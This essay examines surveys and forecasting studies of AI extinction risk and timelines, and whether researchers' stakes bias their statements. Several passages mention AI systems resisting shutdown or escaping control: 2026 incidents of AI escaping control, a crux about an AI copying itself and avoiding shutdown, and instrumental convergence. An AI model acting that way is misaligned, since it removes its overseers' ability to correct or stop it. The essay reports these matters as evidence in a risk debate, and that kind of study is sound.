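The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outdoes people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part. The assumption matters for the question about extremely bad outcomes, because a person who thinks such a machine is impossible still has to say how badly it would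 turn out. But the three questions in the table don't contain the assumption, and their medians were at least as high.

Some of the 5% may reflect outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover any outcome that amounts to the end of humanity, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. AI Impacts concedes that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

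### The gap between 2047 and 2116

Wording had a much larger effect on timelines. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching that point for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116.

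An occupation is a set of tasks, so researchers should give about the same date for when machines can do every task as for when they can do every occupation. They gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. A year earlier the dates had been 2060 and 2164, so changing "task" to "occupation" moved the answer more than a year of rapid progress did. A company could truthfully tell investors that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047, while its lobbyist told legislators that researchers don't expect full automation until the next century.

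The 10% dates were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037. The respondents therefore disagreed less about how soon it might happen than about how long it might take, as one would expect from Ord's account of timelines. But they answered in 2023, and researchers may expect something very different now.

People's estimates of small probabilities also depend on how they are asked. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that estimates of the chance of extinction fell by nearly a factor of a million when people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that she knows of only one such experiment. Her reply is reasonable, but she accepts that the figures are rough estimates and that individual researchers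 must on average be fairly inaccurate, because their predictions vary so widely.

### Who answered, and who didn't

Non-response bias is the error that results when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't. In each team's survey, many more invitees didn't respond than did.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | about 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Started answering | 15% | 7.6% (7,595 people) |
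| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% (5,318) |
| Counted in the results | 15% | 4.3% (4,260) |

O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate for their UCL survey as 7.6%, and AI Impacts gives it as 4%. Both calculations are correct, but the lower figure is more relevant to the findings because it counts only the questionnaires the team used. AI Impacts' own survey had a higher response rate on every measure compared, probably partly because it paid respondents $50 and UCL paid nothing.

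A low response rate doesn't prove that a survey is biased. If the 4% who answered UCL's survey were a random selection, they would represent the rest well, but we can't tell from the numbers alone whether they were. Suppose half of AI Impacts' respondents are worried, meaning that they put the risk at 10% or more. The true share of worried researchers could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the people who didn't respond are worried, to 92.5%, if all of them are. The same calculation for UCL's existential-risk category gives a range from 0.1% to 96%.

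Both extremes are absurd. The next table shows what the less extreme cases would require, for a survey with a 15% response rate in which half the respondents are worried.

| True share of worried researchers | Worried people who answer | Other people who answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 33% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 75% | 8.3% |

Worried researchers could easily be twice as likely to answer, in which case the true share would be a third. But it is very hard to believe that three-quarters of worried researchers answered a long questionnaire from a stranger. So bias could have inflated AI Impacts' result considerably, but it is unlikely to have created most of it.

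Self-selection could more easily have skewed UCL's result. The survey would have found its 3.4% even if 10% of the researchers it invited worried most about existential risk, provided that 1.3% of those researchers and 4.0% of the others answered the question. A gap that small could arise just because some researchers recognized the team's name and others didn't. O'Donovan and colleagues say that some self-selection is likely.

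A self-selected audience can give very different answers from researchers in the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organizers of an event at Harvard asked attendees a version of AI Impacts' first question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. The 1,321 researchers who answered the original question in 2023 had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but much of the gap is probably due to who attended.

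Grace's best evidence against this kind of bias comes from people with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median risk estimate was also 5% among those who answered "a little" or "very little", and AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced that figure. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest.

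This result suggests that campaigners did not skew the survey, but it also means that people who could not remember thinking about the question gave the same answer as the whole group. An answer of 5% from them may mean little more than "unlikely, but who knows". People who had thought about it a lot gave similar or slightly higher numbers, so further thought doesn't seem to make the worry disappear. However, people who were already worried are also more likely to have thought about it.

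The remaining checks are mostly reassuring. About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond gave higher risks, which would make the published figure too low. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to. One reason given was that long-term risks get attention at the expense of systemic problems, and a person with that view seems likely to have lowered the median.

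### How wide the disagreement is

In the 2023 survey, half of the 1,321 researchers gave 5% or less, so their average is at most 5%. For the overall mean to reach 16.2%, the other half must average at least 27%. The field is therefore much more divided than panel A in the first section, where all ten experts said 10%, but less lopsided than panel B, where one person's estimate accounted for almost all of the average.

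Many individual researchers also have mixed expectations. According to AI Impacts, 68% of respondents in 2023 thought that good outcomes from AI that can do every task were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, Luye Bao and her co-authors classed 40.9% as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. A reporter who quotes one optimist and one pessimist would miss these researchers, who may be the most typical.

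Researchers agree more about AI's overall value than about the risk of extinction. In the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. A researcher can hold the majority view and still put the chance of extinction at 10%, if she expects AI to cure diseases in the other 90% of cases.

### Researchers in industry and in universities

If people's jobs shaped their estimates of the danger, researchers at companies should answer differently from academics. Company researchers should give higher estimates if fear helps sell AI, and lower ones if companies protect sales by reassuring customers.

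In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median risk estimate was at least 5% among respondents from both industry and academia. This comparison is coarse, since one group's median could be 5% and the other's 10%. The UCL survey allows a closer comparison, but on less dramatic subjects.

| Answer in the UCL survey | Firms | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Most worried about hype | 7% | 4% |
| Most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% |
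| Most worried about the environment | 0% | 2% |
| Would let companies train AI only on work whose creators have given permission | 43% | 47% |

Company researchers were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. That answer, their silence about the environment and their slightly weaker support for creators' rights are what one would expect if their employers run data centres and need training data. The figures for hype and jobs don't fit that explanation, because an employee who only wanted to help sales would be unlikely to complain about exaggerated claims or warn of unemployment. Most of the gaps are also small. O'Donovan and colleagues report the same p-value, 0.00002, for three different comparisons. It is unlikely to be right for all three, so it is safer to rely on the percentages than on the significance tests.

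The similarity between the two groups doesn't clear the companies. Many academics take money from the industry or hope to work in it, so they are a poor control group. A researcher's survey answers also don't represent her employer, whose press office may say something quite different.

The gap between AI researchers as a whole and the public is larger. Fewer than 1% of UCL's respondents thought that AI couldn't have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Incentives could explain this, since all the researchers, in universities as well as firms, have built careers on AI. A simpler explanation could be that people go into fields they think are worthwhile. When the same two groups picked AI's harms from a list, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. Researchers with a motive to hide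 the harms would have had no reason to agree with the public.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026, Anthropic polled its own employees and American adults about their expectations for AI. It reported in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) that 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

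Staff who own shares in Anthropic would gain a great deal from such a discovery, and a company preparing to sell shares gains from publishing the belief. But the gap could also come from inside knowledge or from the kind of people who apply to work there, so it doesn't favour any of these explanations.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mainly about what comes next. This is slight evidence that the employees weren't simply boasting about their product, since they might then have overrated the current models too. A better test would compare the employees with university researchers who follow the same work but own no shares, or with Anthropic's recruits before they joined.

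### What the two survey teams had to gain

Each team published the result its supporters might have hoped for. AI Impacts studies long-term risks from AI, and Grace says past survey invitations carried the names or logos of several organizations, including the campaign group MIRI. When she varied the logos in 2022, the response rate hardly changed. The project's funders have included Open Philanthropy. Grace's FAQ has a section on whether the survey is "biased to please funders", but it doesn't name them.

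She argues there that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so nobody needs to please funders. This is not very convincing, since the money may be easy to find because funders like the subject. Her other arguments are better. It would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias while trying to bias the results, and the questions have stayed almost identical since 2016, which leaves little room to adjust them towards a preferred answer.

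The UCL team works in science and technology studies, a field that examines how science and society affect each other and often argues for giving the public more say. Responsible AI UK and two British research councils funded the team through a project called Public Voices in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should deal with risks that already concern the public instead of "speculating on future potential risks", and that more public dialogue is possible. A team with this background would naturally welcome the 3% figure. Karanam's article, which makes a stronger claim, appeared on Responsible AI UK's website.

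The teams have also criticized each other. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking researchers for probabilities, as AI Impacts does, treats them as though they had privileged knowledge of the future and reveals little about how diverse or unsure their views are. They also mention that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, which is useful to know but doesn't identify a fault in the method. Their complaint about diversity is partly right, because a respondent who thinks the question is nonsense can only leave it blank. But the spread of the probabilities is itself evidence of diversity, and a list of researchers' greatest worries can't provide that evidence.

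Before the 2026 paper appeared, Grace objected to UCL's low response rate and to the exclusion of 20% of the completed questionnaires. She also said that UCL had not been transparent about how it chose whom to survey. The 2026 paper has since described the method. The team collected 43,325 recent AI papers from a website where researchers post their work, identified 165,226 authors and invited a random selection of them. The invitations reached many people who only use AI in another field, whereas AI Impacts approached authors at six leading venues. These different choices about who counts as an "AI researcher" may explain some of the difference between the results.

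Both teams also stress the size of their surveys. The UCL team writes that its survey is, "we think, the largest conducted". AI Impacts calls its survey of 1,580 people the largest at the time, though its own 2023 survey had 2,778 participants.

### Two surveys published in 2026

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people give ratings, read each other's anonymous reasons and may then revise their ratings. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. It gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical safeguards in place, the panel still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

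"Catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths, or financial losses of $100 billion, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005. These numbers therefore can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 5%, even though they look far more alarming. An expert could expect a catastrophe of this size by 2030 and still think extinction was almost impossible.

Asking about 24 risks one at a time may also have raised the figures. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the panel's answers don't imply a number that high, but perhaps few members would have given one close to it if asked a single question about the overall chance. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as averages of what the experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

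Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the data or the analysis. A bank has no obvious reason to want a high or a low estimate. The choice of experts probably matters more than the funding. People who agree to rate 24 AI risks over several rounds are likely to think the risks are important, and many of the experts are also named as authors of the paper.

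In the other survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, Sandle (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In UCL's survey two years earlier, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025). Opinion may well have shifted between the surveys, but these figures can't show how far, because someone who opposes developing AI as quickly as possible may be content with the current pace. "Slowing or stopping" also groups researchers who want a three-month wait with those who want a permanent ban.

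Sandle took the result as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That would follow if campaigners were no more likely than their colleagues to respond. To judge whether they were, a reader needs to know how many people were invited, what the invitation said and how many replied.

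## Does the disagreement remain when people are rewarded for accuracy?

Surveys can show how far AI researchers disagree, but not why. If interests produced most of the disagreement, it should shrink when both sides are paid for accurate forecasts, see the same evidence and argue for weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to running this test, in a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller study in 2023. In both, people who disagreed about AI at the start still disagreed sharply at the end.

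### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who helped write up the results, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and answered dozens of questions about nearer events. For forecasts that nobody can score, such as those of extinction, the organizers paid people for persuading others and for predicting what other participants would say, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds.

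The tournament's best-known figures, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, are estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, as the Institute's research director explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The estimates for AI alone are lower. "Catastrophe" here means the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years.

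| Median estimate, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts in the AI rows are specialists in AI. Quoting 6%, the figure for extinction from all causes, as the risk from AI doubles their estimate. It also makes the two groups look slightly closer than they are, because they differ sixfold on extinction from all causes but about eightfold on extinction from AI.

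People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of the risk from nuclear war and engineered diseases. A job in AI safety gives nobody a reason to exaggerate the risk of nuclear war, so the pattern looks more like a general view of how fragile the world is than self-interest. It could also come from a shared social circle. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement funds much of the work on these risks.

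Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that confirmation bias may explain the disagreement. When nobody will ever show that a forecast was wrong, people can look for evidence that confirms what they already think. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

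Honest disagreements also grow with the length of the forecast, though. If two economists expect growth of 3% and 5% a year, their forecasts of the size of the economy differ by only 6% after three years, but by a factor of more than four after 75 years.

Some participants blamed the tournament for the continued disagreement. One thought that team loyalty had made both sides stubborn, and another doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects well in comment threads. A third participant remembered waiting more than a week for replies. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The two sides may have failed to persuade each other because they barely talked.

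### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. The sceptics read the main arguments for worrying about AI, and the two groups debated online and in video calls, in which each person had to summarize an opponent's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

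| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outdoes people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

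The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 20% and 0.12% in its abstract are the groups' final median estimates. The gap between the medians narrowed from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the groups' arguments seem to explain little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned from the news that spring.

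The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues also tested whether the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. They and the participants came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

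That change is small because people revise their estimates only as much as an answer surprises them. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and gives a reassuring event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average 25%, as they should, and the more likely one moves her by less than five points. Questions as informative as this one were among the best that participants found.

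The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in aligning AI, meaning getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI seeking power. The incidents of 2026, in which AI systems escaped control, come close to what the sceptics asked for. Asking the same eleven sceptics the same questions again would show whether this evidence changed their minds.

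### Who underestimated AI

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
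| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology, so their better AI forecasts don't show that they understood technology better in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI.

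Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple formula that extended the trend. Accuracy also had no clear relation to people's views on long-term risk, so the scores can't show which group is right about extinction. They are better evidence about timelines. A forecaster who gave 2.3% to the olympiad result underestimated how fast AI would improve, but could still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

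Forecasters have done better since. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for several AI tests in 2025 were close to the results, except on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

### Agreeing on dates but not on risk

In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. By 2026, superforecasters and experts differed little on when to expect AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

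Both groups were asked when most of the panel would agree that there is an AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Their dates assume that this happens before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance, and would be later without that assumption. On that assumption, the experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 40% and 60%, so a rough interpolation puts their overall median at about 2057. All the answers came before METR's November report, which led several forecasters to move their dates earlier.

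The risk estimates of the same panel's experts depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Superforecasters put the chance of a much smaller disaster, one that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, at 70%, and experts put it at 62%. Superforecasters who doubt that AI will wipe out humanity therefore still think it could do serious harm.

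The clearest case of people who agree about AI's arrival and disagree about its danger is still the 2023 study, where both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four points behind the remaining gap:

- how long AI will take to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
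- whether killing every last person would be hard even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Modest differences on points like these multiply. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 90% chance of powerful AI, and that a catastrophe then requires three more things: dangerous goals, a failed response, and the ability to wipe out humanity. Someone who gives each of these about a 60% chance gets 0.9 × 0.6³, or about 19%. Someone who gives each 11% gets 0.9 × 0.11³, or about 0.12%. Their estimates differ by a factor of five or six at each step and by a factor of about 160 at the end. These totals are roughly the positions of the two groups, although the participants did not break down their estimates this way.

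Different starting assumptions lay behind the four points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither assumption obviously serves anyone's financial interest.

A large disagreement over the estimates also doesn't have to mean an equally large disagreement over policy. One sceptic wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the response should be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1% or 25%.

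### Familiarity with the arguments

Sceptics may also disagree because they haven't come across the arguments for worrying. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least worried were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. He divides the experts into two camps, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Experts in the first camp tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

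Field's best-known figure is that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and try to avoid being shut down. But his detailed results imply that 37% knew at least a little about it. The sample is also limited. One in ten of the people he emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which is also Field's own affiliation. The survey included at most about ten safety researchers, and their published averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered those questions.

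The link between familiarity and worry is still believable, but either could cause the other, as in the AI Impacts survey. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. The 2023 study's results are discouraging for that advice, because its sceptics spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the arguments and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

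In *Why They Disagree* (first published December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the sources of disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast instead of asking people directly. They used several language models to break the interviews down into conclusions and the premises behind them, classing each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. They then used the models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments from different speakers and look for premises that could not both be true.

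On extinction, 82% of the 9,182 pairs of arguments reached incompatible conclusions, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. The disputes about extinction came mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes, and rarely from disagreement about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

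Koçak and colleagues used a very different method from the 2023 study and reached much the same diagnosis, which makes both more credible. But three-quarters of the podcast conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to fill in. The method also can't detect a motive, and they don't claim that it can. A guest who was protecting his shares would be unlikely to give them as a premise, and would offer a forecast just as a sincere guest would.

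### The case that nobody knows

Perhaps the experts disagree because the evidence doesn't settle the question. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among informed people is a reason to hold a wide range of dates. Anyone with a narrow range must believe that equally capable people with different expertise are almost certainly wrong, and those people could say the same of them. Ord adds that the rival camps overlap more than their reputations suggest. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave very different median dates for when AI could do nearly all remote jobs, but each person's range covered much of the others'.

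Results from the Institute's panel support him. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from the experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. This puts the panel midway between the first section's two examples, the two forecasters who agree that nobody knows and the two who confidently contradict each other. People who were mainly defending a side would have little reason to admit so much doubt.

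Ord's argument is weaker if the experts aren't equally reliable, and incentives could make some less reliable than others. A reader who discounts Amodei's dates because he runs an AI company should give less weight to the early end of the range. The range would still be wide, because independent forecasters also give wide ranges.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept the uncertainty but expect a much calmer future. They think AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity, and that people will adopt it gradually and can keep it under control. In his slides on the idea, Narayanan writes that the effects will unfold "over decades" and that, on catastrophic risks, "we have work to do but we're on track". In the full essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say they can't be certain and describe what they regard as the median outcome, without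 giving probabilities. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal and to build resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of shocks. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse.

Half the probability lies on outcomes worse than the median, so a person could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the median outcome and still put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Without their probabilities, nobody can tell how far their views are from the concerned group's. Kokotajlo and Lifland have debated them in public, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve. These are again disagreements about causes and forecasts. Both pairs' reputations are also tied to their answers, Kokotajlo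 and Lifland's through *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's through a planned book on normal technology.

### Why the test is weak

The Institute's studies are only modest evidence against the idea that interests are the main cause of the disagreement, because the rewards did not cover the question that divided people most. A bonus for predicting other people's answers is also small compared with the career interests at stake. A safety researcher who decided that the risk was 0.1% would have to question whether the work was worth doing and explain the change to friends and colleagues. A superforecaster known for predicting slow change would also have to explain an estimate of 20%.

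Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. They think the more likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. But the result would look the same if people deferred to friends to keep their friendship.

The researchers also chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided the whole field is. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. Some of those people may have hoped for future grants from it, although participants are anonymous in the published report.

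AI models have no careers or friendships that could bias their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance that AI will kill at least 10% of people by 2050, and a 12.3% chance by 2100. The human experts had given 2% and 5%. But the models learned from text that contains all these arguments, and the companies that trained them have a stake in the answer. The models' forecasts for 2050 also ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

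None of these studies followed the same people as their jobs, shares or funding changed.

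## Do people's statements about AI risk change with their stake in it?

A few well-known people have talked publicly about AI risk for ten years or more, and have founded, joined or resigned from AI companies in that time. If interests shape what people say, their statements should change when their interests do. A fair test has to specify the direction of that change in advance, because both warnings and reassurances can be explained afterwards as good for business.

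### Before and after founding a company

Dario Amodei worried about a race between AI companies years before he helped found Anthropic in 2021, so he didn't invent the worry to sell its products. If he warned about AI to promote Anthropic, as critics say, his warnings should have begun, or become much stronger, after 2021. Alexander links to a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei, who didn't yet work in technology, discussed AI safety strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In July 2017 Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he worked mainly on safety at OpenAI, which was then a non-profit with no shares to give him. He feared that AI companies would race each other and let safety slip, and he hoped they would cooperate. His 2026 essays describe the same race and ask for the same cooperation.

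How worried he was is harder to say. His best-known estimate, a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, dates from 2023, when he already ran the company. Without an earlier figure, nobody can tell whether acquiring a stake changed it.

Anthropic's promises have changed more visibly. Its original safety policy implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but let it revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and within a week SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the policy got looser in steps, each at a higher valuation. But Anthropic's valuation rose at nearly every funding round, so almost any change would have come at a higher one. Still, a promise to stop work costs more to keep as the work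 becomes more valuable, and the policy got looser, as we would expect if incentives influenced it.

Sam Altman also warned about AI early. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a hearing in May 2023, a senator read that sentence back to him and suggested he might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman's reply was about jobs. After another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, complained that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said the industry could do significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction.

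Altman's proposed remedies have changed much more than Amodei's. He wanted a licensing agency in 2023, when senators were keen on one. In May 2025, under an administration that opposed regulation, he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. By September 2026, voters had turned against the industry, and he agreed that it should slow down. His view of the danger may have stayed the same throughout, but his proposals followed the politics closely enough to fit well with an explanation based on incentives.

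Elon Musk wrote in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, more than a year before he co-founded OpenAI. He still puts the risk at about 20% now that he runs a rival to OpenAI. But in early March 2023 he registered a new AI company, X.AI, and later that month he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. That pause would have helped a company that didn't have such a model yet.

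Yann LeCun is the best-known sceptic. Alexander remarks in parentheses that LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried", hinting that the company explains his lack of worry. But LeCun was already arguing in 2019 that there was no reason to expect AI to want to dominate people. He worked for Facebook at the time, so he had a stake then too. His opinion of language models is a better test, because it stayed the same when his interest reversed. For years he said they would never reach human-level intelligence, while his employer was spending billions of dollars on them. He then left to start a company that is developing an alternative, so the same claim now helps him.

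### What the people who left gave up

If salaries and shares keep people quiet about AI risk, they should sound more alarmed after they leave their companies. People who still own shares should sound the most alarmed if alarm helps to sell AI.

| Person | What they did | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | His job, at 75 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Remained a professor and began campaigning in 2023 | No documented loss of money |
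| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 and joined its non-profit's safety team in 2026 | No documented figure |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | Put about $2 million in shares at risk |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic in 2026 | All his Anthropic shares, of undisclosed value |
| Evan Hubinger | Stayed at Anthropic | Nothing so far |

In early 2023, while he still worked for Google, Hinton stopped believing that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away. Google's interests can't easily explain the change, since they were the same before and after it. He later left the company, but he said he was getting too old for technical work, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have.

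Kokotajlo risked more money. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and he refused although he expected to lose his shares. OpenAI later said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, but he didn't know that when he refused, so his refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Employees must stay six months before they own any shares, so he left with none. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, although a *Wall Street Journal* reporter said on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that he no longer had "skin in the game". Those shares would probably lose value if governments adopted the temporary ban on improving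 AI that he suggested, which makes his warning more credible. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, which an employee with a grudge would probably have left out, and that he was worried about what competition would make it do later.

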